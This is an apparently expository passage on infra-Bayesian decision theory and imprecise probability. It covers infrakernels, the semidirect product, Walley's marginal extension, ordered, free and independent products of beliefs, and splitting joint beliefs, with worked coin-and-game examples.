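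Lower semicontinuity suits a worst-case theory because a lower semicontinuous function always attains its minimum on a compact set. This rules out the dial, where Murphy had no worst choice. But h must then assign values to some discontinuous functions. For a lower semicontinuous function φ that is bounded below, h(φ) is the supremum of h(φ′) over all bounded continuous φ′ that never exceed φ. If the ball's position is uniformly distributed on both sides of the ridge, this gives the bet on "left" an expected value of 1/2. Diffractor (2021) proved in *Infra-Domain proofs 1* that the limit of an increasing sequence of such functions is also lower semicontinuous and bounded below. In later work with Kosoy, Appel used "infrakernel" for any map from points to beliefs, and listed the continuity conditions separately wherever a theorem needed them.

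Appel later found that some of the earlier results on distance and convergence were wrong, and that others concerned the wrong topology (notion of closeness). The proof that functionals correspond to sets of a-measures had the same fault. For example, the functional that gives a payoff on the natural numbers its lower limit as n goes to infinity is monotone, concave, normalised and 1-Lipschitz, but it doesn't come from any set of a-measures. Suppose it did, and let fₙ be 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 beyond. Every fₙ has value 1, so every a-measure (m, b) in the set would need m(fₙ) + b to be at least 1 for all n. Since m(fₙ) shrinks to 0, b would have to be at least 1, and the payoff 0 would then have a value of at least 1 rather than 0. The fifth condition on infradistributions excludes this functional, but the proof still needed repair.

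The repair started from a different notion of convergence for payoffs, strict convergence, in which a sequence converges uniformly on every compact set and one bound holds for the whole sequence. This is exactly what guarantees that μₙ(fₙ) converges to μ(f) whenever the distributions μₙ converge to μ. Appel then required h to be continuous in the matching topology on payoffs. For monotone, concave, 1-Lipschitz functionals with h(0) ≥ 0, this continuity ensures that a set of a-measures exists. It is also equivalent to a weaker form of the fifth condition, in which the compact set may depend on a bound for the payoffs as well as on ε.

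The example with natural numbers passes this weaker test. If payoffs lie between −B and B, Murphy never gains more than 2B by switching outputs, so he never accepts a penalty above 2B. For these payoffs, the numbers up to 2B therefore determine every K(x). Appel also redefined the distance between beliefs so that it divides by the square of the payoff's largest absolute value. In the compensation game, K(1/n) is now at most 1/n from K(0), so it converges to K(0).

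With these changes, a map K is bounded and continuous exactly when it satisfies pointwise convergence and has shared almost-supports in the weaker sense. The boundedness requirement concerns only K(x)(0), and normalised beliefs always meet it, so for them an infrakernel is a continuous map. The result covers only 1-Lipschitz beliefs, so it excludes the normalised belief about the two-headed coin, where some weights reach 7/6. An agent can avoid such weights by not rescaling after an update.

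Given shared almost-supports in the weaker sense, lower semicontinuity is equivalent to continuity under a one-sided distance, which measures only how far K(xₙ) falls below K(x). In terms of sets, this means that if a-measures available to Murphy at inputs approaching x converge, their limit is available to him at x. At the top of the ridge, he must therefore be able to choose either left or right.

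## The semidirect product: joint beliefs built in two stages

Pushing a belief about the coin through an infrakernel gives a belief about the game, but the new belief leaves out how the coin landed. It can't value a bet that pays only if the coin lands heads and the player wins. The semidirect product keeps both stages. It combines a belief h over X and an infrakernel K from X to Y into a joint belief h⋉K over the pairs (x, y). A payoff f on pairs has the value

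(h⋉K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

We evaluate the formula from the inside out. For a fixed x, f(x, y) is a payoff that depends only on y, and K(x) gives its worst-case value. These values, one for each x, form a payoff on X, to which we then apply h. This is backward induction, the standard way to solve a game with several moves by working back from the last one. Murphy makes his second move knowing x, so we first work out his best reply to each x, then his first move given those replies.

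### The coin and the game

As before, the coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it lands heads, the player moves first and wins with probability between 0.5 and 0.8. If it lands tails, she moves second and wins with probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

A bet on her winning ignores the coin, so it keeps the value of 0.26 that it had under the pushforward. The same steps now value bets that depend on both the coin and the game:

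| The bet pays 1 if | Worth after heads | Worth after tails | Murphy's chance of heads | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wins | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| The coin lands heads and she wins | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Whoever moves first wins | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Whoever moves second wins | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

The last two bets are on opposite outcomes, so the first mover's chance of winning lies between 0.58 and 0.86. In the bet on the first mover, Murphy can give our player her lowest chance after heads and her highest after tails, because his second move may depend on the coin.

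Murphy has two extreme choices for the coin and two for the game after each outcome, so there are eight extreme plans. Backward induction finds the worst plan with three small minimisations. With 20 inputs and two extreme choices after each, there are over a million plans for the second stage, but the formula needs only 20 minimisations there.

Several earlier operations are special cases of the semidirect product or can be recovered from it. If f ignores x, the formula reduces to the one for K∗(h), so the pushforward through K is the semidirect product projected to Y. For example, if X is a list of hypotheses, K∗(h) is the belief about observations that the prior h induces, while h⋉K also covers bets on which hypothesis is right. If K comes from an ordinary function g, h⋉K is the pushforward of h along x ↦ (x, g(x)). If K(x) is the same for every x, h⋉K is the ordered product of two separate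 beliefs.

### Why the result is an infradistribution

Since h accepts only bounded continuous payoffs, the inner function x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y)) must be bounded and continuous. For the pushforward, continuity was exactly the pointwise convergence condition, because every K(x) was applied to the same payoff. Here both K(x) and the payoff change with x. *LBIT Proofs 3*, one of the sets of proofs behind Kosoy and Appel's theory, handles these two changes one at a time.

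Suppose the inputs xₙ converge to x. Together with their limit they form a compact set, so the third condition on infrakernels gives one compact set C of outputs that almost determines every K(xₙ), to within ε. Since f is uniformly continuous on the pairs made from these inputs and the outputs in C, for large n f(xₙ, y) is within some small δ of f(x, y) for every y in C. Outside C the two payoffs may differ by as much as 2M, where M is the largest absolute value of f. If L is the common Lipschitz bound, replacing f(xₙ, y) with f(x, y) changes the value under K(xₙ) by at most Lδ + 2εM, which we can make arbitrarily small. The new payoff doesn't vary with n, so its value under K(xₙ) converges to its value under K(x) by pointwise convergence, and the inner function is therefore continuous. It is also bounded, since its values lie between −LM and LM.

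The five conditions on h⋉K then follow by the same steps as for K∗(h). Monotonicity, normalisation and concavity carry over from each K(x) to the inner function, and then through h to h⋉K. The Lipschitz constants of h and K multiply again, so three stages with a constant of 2 each can reach 8, whereas any number of 1-Lipschitz stages keeps the constant at 1. For the fifth condition, the compact set must now be a set of pairs. If A almost determines h, and B almost determines K(x) for every x in A, then A × B almost determines h⋉K.

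If h and every K(x) belong to the same one of the four main classes, so does h⋉K. Sharpness is also preserved, but this is harder to prove. If h lets Murphy choose any x in a compact set, and K(x) lets him choose any y in a compact set C(x), then h⋉K lets him choose any pair (x, y) that meets both conditions. *LBIT Proofs 3* shows that these pairs form a compact set. Pointwise convergence makes C(x) vary continuously with x, so any limit of allowed pairs is also allowed.

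### Murphy's choices in the set form

As with the pushforward, Murphy picks an a-measure (m, b) from H and makes a bounded, measurable choice of a-measures (mₓ, bₓ) from the sets K(x). These now combine into an a-measure over pairs, which gives f the value

b + ∫ (mₓ(f(x, ·)) + bₓ) dm(x).

Here f(x, ·) is short for the payoff y ↦ f(x, y). For a given (m, b), Murphy minimizes the integral by minimizing the bracket at every x, and the bracket's infimum is K(x)(f(x, ·)). Taking the infimum over (m, b) then gives h of the inner function, as the definition requires. As before, the full set also contains mixtures, limits and copies with larger offsets.

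The measure part combines a marginal and a kernel into a joint measure, as usual. If A is a set of inputs and B is a set of outputs, the joint measure of A × B is the integral of mₓ(B) over x in A with respect to the marginal. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* defines its semidirect product directly on sets of measures and extends each joint measure to more complicated sets of pairs in the standard way.

The offsets bₓ fit into the same construction if we add an extra point to Y and set every payoff to 1 there. The a-measure (mₓ, bₓ) then becomes a plain measure with weight bₓ on the extra point. Combining m with these measures gives a measure on pairs. For each x, one pair contains the extra point, and every payoff is 1 there, so we can merge these pairs into a single point without changing any value. The weight on the merged point is the integral of bₓ against m. Adding the original b gives the offset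 of the joint a-measure.

For example, suppose that after tails the organiser can either let the player play, in which case she wins with probability 0.3, or award her a loss and pay 0.2 in compensation. Nobody knows how the organiser will decide, so

K(tails)(f) = min(0.3·f(win) + 0.7·f(loss), f(loss) + 0.2).

A bet on a win is still worth 0.5 after heads, but only 0.2 after tails, because Murphy prefers the compensation. He gives heads a chance of 0.4, so the bet is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The corresponding a-measure puts weight 0.2 on heads and a win, 0.2 on heads and a loss, and 0.6 on tails and a loss. The organiser pays the compensation of 0.2 only if the coin lands tails, so the offset is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

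If h and every K(x) are crisp, all the offsets are 0 and the set has a simple description. It consists of exactly the joint distributions whose marginal over X belongs to the set for h and whose conditional distribution given x belongs to the set for K(x). (The second requirement may fail on a set of inputs with probability 0, where conditional distributions are arbitrary.)

This description already includes every mixture of the joint distributions. Suppose one joint distribution has a 0.4 chance of heads and a 0.5 chance of winning after heads, while another has chances of 0.6 and 0.8. Their even mixture has a 0.5 chance of heads and a 0.34 chance of heads and a win, so the chance of winning after heads is 0.68. This is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.8, closer to 0.8 because heads is more likely under the second distribution. A convex set contains all such averages of its members. Because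 K is continuous, the set of joint distributions also contains its limits.

### Recovering the first belief

With ordinary probabilities, adding a second stage can't change the distribution of the first. The corresponding statement for infradistributions is that projecting h⋉K back to X returns h. A payoff f that depends only on x is a constant as far as K(x) is concerned, so the projection gives it the value

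h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x))).

If every K(x) is C-additive, then K(x)(f(x)) = f(x), and the whole expression equals h(f). This requires no further conditions on h. For example, the organiser's compensation doesn't affect the result, because K(tails) is C-additive even though it isn't crisp.

The condition is also necessary for projection to work for every h. If h is certainty about a single input x, the projection gives the constant payoff c the value K(x)(c), which must equal c.

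Normalisation isn't enough, because it fixes K(x)(c) only at c = 0 and c = 1. For a distribution μ over Y, let the set for every K(x) come from the two a-measures (2μ, 0) and (0, 1). Then

K(x)(f) = min(2μ(f), 1),

which sends the constant c to min(2c, 1). This is a legitimate infradistribution, since it sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. But a guaranteed payoff of 1/4 is worth 1/2 under it. Suppose a bet on the coin pays 1/4 on heads and nothing on tails. Under h it is worth 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, yet after we add the second stage and project back, it is worth 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. The second stage has changed the value of a bet that doesn't depend on it.

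An agent could arrive at such a K(x) by updating. Suppose an observation is certain under one hypothesis and impossible under another, and the agent expected a reward of 1/2 under the second. After the observation, the first hypothesis contributes (μ, 0) and the second contributes only its stored reward, (0, 1/2). Normalisation then doubles both pairs.

The direction of the error depends on the payoff. K(x)(c) is concave in c and equals 0 at c = 0 and 1 at c = 1, so it lies on or above c between 0 and 1 and on or below c elsewhere. In the example, a guaranteed loss of 1/4 becomes a loss of 1/2. Projection can overvalue payoffs between 0 and 1 and undervalue negative ones, so the projected belief may be neither more nor less informative than h.

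### Folding several kernels into one

Many processes have more than two stages, and what happens at each stage may depend on everything before it. Let K₀ go from X₀ to X₁, and let K₁ go from pairs (x₀, x₁) to X₂. Starting with a belief h over X₀, we can form h⋉K₀ and then (h⋉K₀)⋉K₁. Alternatively, we can first fold the two kernels into one, which takes each x₀ to a joint belief about x₁ and x₂:

K(x₀) = K₀(x₀) ⋉ (x₁ ↦ K₁(x₀, x₁)).

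Both routes give the same joint belief, because h⋉K and (h⋉K₀)⋉K₁ both unfold to

h(x₀ ↦ K₀(x₀)(x₁ ↦ K₁(x₀, x₁)(x₂ ↦ f(x₀, x₁, x₂)))).

Suppose the player gets a second game if she wins the first. Her probability of winning the second is between 0.6 and 0.9 if she moved first in the first game, and between 0.3 and 0.5 if she moved second. We want the value of a bet that she wins both. Combining the two kernels first gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 after heads and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 after tails. Applying the belief about the coin to these values gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.138. We get the same value if we start with the joint belief about the coin and the first game, and use it to value a payoff of 0.6 on heads and a win, 0.3 on tails and a win, and 0 otherwise.

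Repeating the fold turns any finite list of kernels into a single one. *LBIT Proofs 3* proves by induction that each resulting kernel meets the three conditions on infrakernels. The Lipschitz bounds multiply as before. To find a shared compact set, the proof splits the permitted error ε equally between the stages already folded and the new one. It then divides each half by the other part's Lipschitz bound, since a steep functional magnifies errors from the other part. An infinite list also needs a limit, and the known theorem for that case assumes C-additive kernels.

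### Marginal extension in imprecise probability

For crisp beliefs, the formula is older than infra-Bayesianism. In a 1991 book on imprecise probability, the statistician Peter Walley described a person's beliefs by the prices they would pay for gambles, which are bounded payoffs that depend on something unknown. A lower prevision assigns each gamble the supremum of those prices. It is coherent if no finite combination of acceptable purchases leads to a sure loss or commits the person to a higher price for any gamble than the one stated.

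In *Forward Irrelevance*, De Cooman and Miranda (2007) list some consequences of coherence, including the two that together make a belief crisp. Multiplying a gamble by a nonnegative number multiplies its price by that number, and adding a constant to the gamble adds the constant to its price. The remaining differences between lower previsions and infradistributions are in regularity. Lower previsions can be defined on discontinuous gambles, and the probabilities behind them need only be finitely additive, so total ignorance about a natural number is a coherent lower prevision but not an infradistribution.

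Walley's Marginal Extension Theorem starts with prices for gambles on X, and with prices for gambles on Y that apply once x is known. Neither list has to be complete. The theorem first extends both lists to all gambles, setting each missing price as low as coherence allows. Call the results E₁ and E(· | x). The lowest joint lower prevision that is coherent with both, in Walley's sense, is then

M(f) = E₁(x ↦ E(f(x, ·) | x)).

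This is the formula for the semidirect product, so the theorem gives a reason to choose h⋉K when h and K are crisp. In that case, h⋉K is the most cautious joint belief that fits them, and it adds no assumption about how the stages are related.

For single distributions, the formula is the law of iterated expectations, and a marginal and its conditionals determine the joint distribution. With sets of distributions, more than one joint belief can fit the same marginal and conditionals. Suppose we toss a coin twice, and its chance of heads, p, is fixed but known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance that the two tosses differ is 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48. If we keep only the interval for the first toss and the same interval for the second toss after each result, marginal extension gives a bet on different results a value of 0.4, because Murphy can make the second toss favour heads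 after heads and tails after tails. Neither h nor K contains the information that both tosses share one bias.

Miranda and De Cooman extended Walley's theorem to any finite number of variables. Their joint lower prevision, the marginal extension, values a gamble by working back from the last variable to the first, as the folded kernel does. They also proved a lower envelope theorem, which De Cooman and Miranda restate for the case where earlier variables don't affect beliefs about later ones. We can build a joint probability by choosing a distribution for the first variable from its set and, for each possible history, a distribution for the next variable from the set that applies there. The theorem shows that the marginal extension values a gamble at its minimum expected value over all joint probabilities built this way. This is the set form of the semidirect product for crisp beliefs. It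 can also be read without Murphy. In that reading, one unknown probability is the true one and the set contains all the candidates.

Coherent lower previsions are always C-additive, so projecting a marginal extension onto X returns the original prices. Kosoy and Appel gave up this guarantee for the sake of updating. When h and K are crisp, an agent that observes x can adopt K(x) as its new belief, with no offset. Improving the agent's prospects at one x never lowers the value of h, so the agent still has reason to follow its original plan.

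Observing y while x stays hidden is harder. In the game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the first stage is the unknown environment, and the agent sees only the coin, which belongs to the second stage. Its belief after heads was min(f(COPY) + 0.5, f(REVERSE HEADS)), with an offset of 0.5 on COPY. If a further stage K follows, the semidirect product gives a payoff f the value

min(K(COPY)(f(COPY, ·)) + 0.5, K(REVERSE HEADS)(f(REVERSE HEADS, ·))).

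Marginal extension can't start from this belief, because no coherent lower prevision has an offset.

Offsets also mean that the value of a bet need not be proportional to its stakes. In Walley's theory, multiplying the stakes by ten always multiplies the value by ten. When the organiser could pay 0.2 in compensation, a bet paying 1 on a win was worth 0.32. If the bet pays 10 instead, it is worth 5 after heads but still 0.2 after tails, because the compensation stays the same. Its value is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 2.12, less than the 3.2 that proportional scaling would give.

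## Three ways to combine two separate beliefs

In probability theory, the standard way to combine a distribution over x with a separate distribution over y is to multiply their probabilities. Infradistributions have three counterparts of this product, the ordered, free and independent products, which differ in how far Murphy may link the two variables. Let h₁ be a belief over X and h₂ a belief over Y, with sets H₁ and H₂.

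The ordered product is the semidirect product in which the belief about y is the same after every x:

(h₁⋉h₂)(f) = h₁(x ↦ h₂(y ↦ f(x, y))).

Murphy always has the same options for y, but he sees x before choosing among them.

The free product, h₁∗h₂, lets Murphy link x and y in any way that respects both beliefs. Its set is the intersection of the two pullbacks, which contains every a-measure over pairs that projects into H₁ on X and into H₂ on Y.

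The independent product, h₁⊗h₂, limits what can be learned about either variable from the other. If both beliefs are crisp, its set contains the joint distributions for which the distribution of y given any x lies in H₂ and the distribution of x given any y lies in H₁. Appel defined the product as the intersection of two ordered products, one that starts with total ignorance about x and continues with h₂, and one that starts with total ignorance about y and continues with h₁. For crisp beliefs, intersecting h₁⋉h₂ with h₂⋉h₁ gives the same set, because the overall distribution of x is an average of its distributions given each y and so lies in H₁, which is convex.

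The symbols vary between sources. Kosoy and Appel first used × for the ordered product, which they called the direct product. Appel later used × for the independent product and ⊗ for the free product. Work on imprecise probability uses ⊗ for its version of the independent product, as the formulas here do.

### Matching a coin to an unknown bit

Suppose x is the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and y is a bit we know nothing about. A bet pays 1 if x = y.

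If the coin comes first in the ordered product, Murphy sees it and picks the other value for the bit, so the bet is worth 0. If the bit comes first, the coin matches it with probability 1/2 whatever Murphy picked, so the bet is worth 1/2. The free product gives 0, because it contains the joint distribution in which the coin is fair and the bit is always its opposite. The independent product requires the coin to be fair given either value of the bit, which excludes that distribution and makes the bet worth 1/2.

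| Joint belief | Fair coin x, unknown bit y | Two fair coins | Two coins, each with a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, x first | 0 | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| Ordered, y first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| Free | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.4 |

With two fair coins, both ordered products and the independent product reduce to the ordinary product distribution. The free product does not, because it also contains the distribution in which the coins always land on opposite sides.

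The last column shows that even the independent product allows some correlation. Suppose each of the two matching results has probability 0.2 and each of the two mismatched results has probability 0.3. Each coin is then fair overall, but once we see either coin, the other has only a 0.4 chance of matching it. This is within the permitted range, so the independent product contains this distribution.

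### The bets behind each product

The differences are easier to see in terms of buying bets. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (De Bock, 2017) studies the most cautious joint belief that has given marginals and under which learning either variable leaves beliefs about the other unchanged. This joint belief is called the independent natural extension, and for crisp beliefs over finite spaces it is the same as the independent product. De Bock builds it from bets on each variable alone and bets on one variable that are called off unless the other meets some condition. The value of a joint payoff is the highest total price of a combination of these bets that never pays more than the joint payoff.

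The free product uses no called-off bets. For crisp beliefs, the formula for an intersection simplifies to

(h₁∗h₂)(f) = sup of h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂), over all f₁ and f₂ with f₁(x) + f₂(y) ≤ f(x, y).

With two fair coins, the matching bet pays nothing on a mismatch, so f₁(0) + f₂(1) and f₁(1) + f₂(0) are both at most 0. Adding these inequalities and halving gives h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂) ≤ 0. Separate bets on the two coins therefore can't give the matching bet a value above 0.

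Called-off bets can be combined into a bet that the two coins match. Suppose you buy two bets for 1/2 each. One pays 1 if the second coin lands 0, but is called off and refunded unless the first coin lands 0. The other pays 1 if the second coin lands 1, but is called off and refunded unless the first coin lands 1. Exactly one of the bets goes ahead, so after the refund the pair costs 1/2 and pays 1 if the coins match.

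The ordered product h₁⋉h₂ allows bets on y that depend on x, but not bets on x that depend on y. The order therefore matters when combining beliefs about the coin and the unknown bit, because a bet on the bit is worth nothing however the coin landed, while a bet on the coin is worth 1/2 whatever the bit is. The independent product allows both kinds of called-off bet, so it gives the higher value.

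For crisp beliefs, all three products give the payoff f(x) + g(y) the value h₁(f) + h₂(g). De Bock proved this property, called external additivity, without using called-off bets.

### Order, existence and projections

The ordered product is associative, because the grouping of stages never matters in a semidirect product, but it isn't commutative, as the example of the unknown bit shows. The free product is associative and commutative, because intersection is. The independent product is commutative by definition. For crisp beliefs over finite spaces it is also associative. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (de Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010) states this for the independent natural extension of any finite number of variables. However we bracket the product, it requires the distribution of each variable, given all the others, to lie in that variable's own set.

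The ordered product always exists, but the free product may not. An a-measure over pairs has one total weight λ and one offset b, and both of its projections inherit them. Kosoy and Appel showed that the free product exists exactly when two conditions hold:

1. H₁ and H₂ contain a-measures with b = 0 and the same λ.
2. They contain a-measures with the same λ and the same b, where λ + b = 1.

Both conditions hold if each belief is homogeneous or 1-Lipschitz, because each belief's set then contains an ordinary probability distribution, with λ = 1 and b = 0. They fail for a fair coin combined with the belief min(2μ(f), 1), which earlier changed the value of a bet on the previous stage. The coin's a-measures all have λ = 1, and the other belief's a-measures with λ = 1 all have b of at least 1/2, so the payoff 0 would be worth 1/2 under the combined belief.

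Noncompact spaces create no further problems, although the separate pullbacks may not be infradistributions on them. If a joint measure's projections lie almost entirely in compact sets A and B, the measure lies almost entirely in A × B, which is also compact.

The independent product of two crisp beliefs always exists, because its set contains the ordinary product of any distribution in H₁ with any distribution in H₂. Appel's definition uses total ignorance, so it needs compact spaces. Defining the product as the intersection of the two ordered products avoids this restriction.

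Miranda and Zaffalon found lower previsions on infinite spaces that have no independent natural extension under Walley's notion of coherence. De Bock showed that one always exists under Peter Williams's weaker notion, which tests only finitely many bets at a time.

If h₁ and h₂ are both C-additive, projecting the ordered or free product returns both of them. Otherwise, the projections of the free product can be more informative than the original beliefs. For example, let h₁(f) = min(μ(f), 1), which means the draw from μ may never happen, and the agent then receives 1. In the free product with a fair coin, every a-measure has λ = 1, so the possibility of no draw disappears. The projection gives f the value μ(f), so the value of a constant payoff of 2 rises from 1 to 2.

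| Property | Ordered | Free | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Yes | Yes | Yes, for crisp beliefs over finite spaces |
| Commutative | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exists | Always | If weights and offsets can match | Always for crisp beliefs |
| Projections return both beliefs | If both are C-additive | If both are C-additive | If both are crisp |

Offsets also combine differently in the ordered product than in the other two. Suppose a player enters two games, and in each the organiser can either let her win or make her lose and pay her 0.2 in compensation. The belief about each game is min(f(win), f(loss) + 0.2), and the payoff is the number of games she wins. The ordered product values it at 0.4, because she can be compensated for losing each game. The free and independent products value it at 0.2, because a single offset of 0.2 satisfies both sets. External additivity can therefore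 fail for these two products when the beliefs have offsets, as they often do after an update.

Kosoy and Appel also defined a coproduct, h₁⊕h₂, for cases where the outcome is a point of X or a point of Y, but nobody knows which. For example, the next event may be a coin toss or a die roll. The coproduct is the worst-case union of the two beliefs over the combined space, so the value of a payoff is the smaller of its values under h₁ on X and h₂ on Y.

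### Factorisation

For independent random variables, the expected value of f(x)·g(y) is the expected value of f times that of g. Appel stated a matching theorem for the independent product of crisp beliefs:

(h₁⊗h₂)(f·g) = h₁(f)·h₂(g).

The theorem covered all real-valued functions, but it fails for some with negative values. Let f be the constant −1, and let g be 1 if a coin with a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of heads lands heads, and 0 otherwise. The product f·g is then −1 on heads and 0 on tails. Murphy picks a 0.6 chance of heads, which gives f·g an expected value of −0.6, while the right side of the equation is −1 × 0.4 = −0.4.

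The equation does hold when f and g are nonnegative. For any joint distribution in the set for h₁⊗h₂, the expected value of f·g is the average over x of f(x) times the expected value of g given x. That conditional expectation is at least h₂(g), so the average is at least h₂(g) times the expected value of f. The expected value of f is at least h₁(f), so the average is at least h₁(f)·h₂(g). Murphy can achieve this bound by multiplying the worst distribution for f in H₁ by the worst for g in H₂.

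If f is nonnegative but g may be negative, the correct value depends on the sign of h₂(g). De Bock gives the rule:

- If h₂(g) ≥ 0, the value is h₁(f)·h₂(g).
- If h₂(g) ≤ 0, the value is −h₁(−f)·h₂(g).

Here −h₁(−f) is the highest expected value of f in H₁. When g is worth a loss, Murphy wants f as large as possible. On infinite spaces, the rule can require extra measurability conditions on f if bets may be called off only according to the exact value of the other variable. De Bock therefore prefers to allow any subset of that variable's values as the condition.

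The proof for nonnegative functions used only the marginal of x and the conditional distributions of y, so it also works for the ordered product. It doesn't work for the free product, which assigns a value of 0 rather than 1/4 to a bet that two fair coins both land heads.

Appel also proved that the entropy of the independent product is the sum of the two beliefs' entropies, where the entropy of a crisp belief is the largest entropy of any distribution in its set. The same is true of the other two combinations, because all three joint sets contain the ordinary product of the two maximum-entropy distributions, and no joint distribution has more entropy than the sum of its marginals' entropies.

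Unlike the ordered product, the independent product is symmetric in x and y. De Bock's rule for the independent product requires only one of the two functions to be nonnegative, and it can be either one. For the ordered product h₁⋉h₂, it must be the function of x.

To see the difference, suppose two coins each have a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Let f equal 3 if the first coin lands heads and −2 if it lands tails, and let g equal 1 if the second lands heads and 0 otherwise. Murphy minimizes the expected value of f by choosing a 0.4 chance of heads, which gives 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, so f·g has value 0 under the independent product.

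When the first coin comes first in the ordered product, Murphy can see whether f is a gain or a loss before he chooses the second coin's chance of heads. After heads he chooses 0.4, so f·g is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. After tails he chooses 0.6, so f·g is worth −1.2. The overall value is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.2 = −0.24.

Under this ordered product, seeing the second coin can change beliefs about the first, but not the other way around. With Murphy's choices in the example, the second coin lands heads with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. If it does, the chance that the first coin landed heads is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31, which is outside the permitted range.

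De Cooman and colleagues use both constructions in an algorithm for tree-shaped networks of variables. The algorithm combines the branches below a node with the independent natural extension, then adds the node by marginal extension, the crisp form of the semidirect product. Factorisation lets the algorithm update beliefs in time proportional to the number of nodes.

### The strong product

Researchers in imprecise probability have also defined independence in other ways. Couso, Moral and Walley argue in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (1999) that different definitions suit different situations, and they compare six definitions in *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* (2000).

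A common choice is the strong product. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) describes it as a list of joint distributions that each make the variables independent in the ordinary sense. The value of a payoff is its lowest expected value over the list. Murphy picks one distribution from each belief's set and multiplies them, so if the beliefs are about two coins, he can't make one coin's bias depend on how the other lands.

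For the two coins with a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of heads, his worst choice for the matching bet is to give one coin a 0.4 chance and the other 0.6. The coins then match with probability 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, compared with 0.4 under the independent product. The strong product is also symmetric and satisfies De Bock's rule for factorisation, so the independent product is not the only one with these properties.

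The choice between them depends on what the sets represent. The strong product fits when each variable has one true but unknown distribution and the variables are independent. De Cooman and colleagues argue that if the sets describe an expert's beliefs, there may be no precise distribution behind them, and assuming strong independence can then lead to overconfident conclusions.

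## Splitting a joint belief back into stages

The semidirect product h⋉K builds a joint belief from a belief about x and a belief about y given x. With ordinary probabilities, one can always reverse this step. The disintegration theorem states that every joint distribution ν over X×Y, for Polish spaces X and Y, is a marginal followed by a kernel. If ν_X is the marginal over X, some kernel κ assigns each x a probability distribution κₓ over Y such that

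ν(A × B) = ∫ κₓ(B) dν_X(x), with x ranging over A,

for all measurable sets A of inputs and B of outputs. Any two such kernels agree except on a set of inputs with probability 0. Hirata (2023), in *Disintegration Theorem*, gives a computer-checked proof. The theorem is what makes "the distribution of y given x" meaningful when x is a real number and each single value of x has probability 0.

Infradistributions have no such theorem. A joint belief is splittable if it equals h⋉K for some h and K, and some simple joint beliefs are not splittable.

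### A coin and an independent bit

Take the independent product of the fair coin x and the unknown bit y. Its set contains one joint distribution for each possible chance that y is 1. A payoff f has the value

min over y of (f(0, y) + f(1, y))/2,

so a bet that pays 1 if x = y is worth 1/2.

Suppose this belief were h⋉K. A bet that pays 1 if x and y are both 0 is worth 0, because y might always be 1. A payoff of c whenever x is 0, whatever y is, is worth c/2. As c rises from 0 to 1, K(0)(c) rises continuously from 0 to 1, so at some c it equals the value that K(0) gives to a bet on y = 0. For this c, the two joint payoffs have the same value under K(0), and both are 0 when x = 1. The semidirect product depends only on the values under K(0) and K(1), so it must value the two payoffs equally. Then c/2 = 0, so c = 0 and K(0) gives the bet on y = 0 a value of K(0)(0) = 0. By the same argument,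 K(1) gives a bet on y = 1 a value of 0. Backward induction then gives the bet on x = y a value of h(0) = 0, which contradicts its value of 1/2 under the joint belief.

The argument allows any h and K, including ones with offsets, but it depends on the order of the stages. With the bit first, the belief splits into total ignorance about y followed by a fair coin whatever y is.

### The smallest splittable superset

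Appel proved that every crisp joint belief has a smallest splittable superset. Its first stage h is the projection of the joint belief to X. On finite spaces, its second stage K(x) consists of the conditional distributions of y given x, taken from every member of the joint belief that gives x positive probability, and the limits of these distributions.

In the coin and bit example, the probability of y = 1 can be anything from 0 to 1 after either coin result, so K(x) is total ignorance for both values of x. The enlarged set contains every joint distribution in which the coin is fair, including the one in which the bit is always the opposite of the coin, so the worst-case probability that x = y drops from 1/2 to 0.

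On infinite spaces, a joint distribution determines its conditional distributions only up to a set of inputs with probability 0, so one can't simply collect them at each x. Appel instead used closed sets of pairs (x, π), where π is a distribution over Y. Such a set encloses a joint distribution μ if, for almost every x under μ's marginal, it contains x paired with μ's conditional distribution at x. It encloses a belief if it encloses every distribution in the belief's set. The intersection of all the closed sets that enclose the belief is the smallest set of allowed conditionals. K(x) consists of the distributions paired with x in this intersection, together with their mixtures.

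Because the intersection is closed, K is lower semicontinuous. At the top of the ridge, for example, the construction gives total ignorance about which way the ball rolls. If the ball's position is uniformly distributed, this does not change any values, because the ball lands exactly at the top with probability 0.

But requiring closure can lose information even when the belief is a single probability distribution. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let A be a set such that both A and its complement have positive length inside every interval. Let y be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. The classical theorem can split this distribution because it only requires kernels to be measurable. A closed enclosing set must pair every x with both the certainty that y = 0 and the certainty that y = 1. K(x) is then total ignorance about y at every x, so the worst-case expected value of a bet that pays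 1 if y = 1 falls from the length of A to 0.

Enlarging a belief never raises the value of a payoff, and this enlargement leaves the value of bets on x alone unchanged. It drops any constraints that link the conditional distributions at different inputs. That is why marginal extension lowered the value of a bet that two tosses with the same unknown bias would give different results from 0.48 to 0.4.

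Enlarging for one order can also spoil the other. The enlarged belief about the coin and the bit allows the coin to equal the bit, so the coin's conditional distribution given the bit can be anything. If we enlarge the belief again so that it splits with the bit first, we get total ignorance about both. A bet on the coin, which is known to be fair, is then worth 0 instead of 1/2.

### Rectangularity

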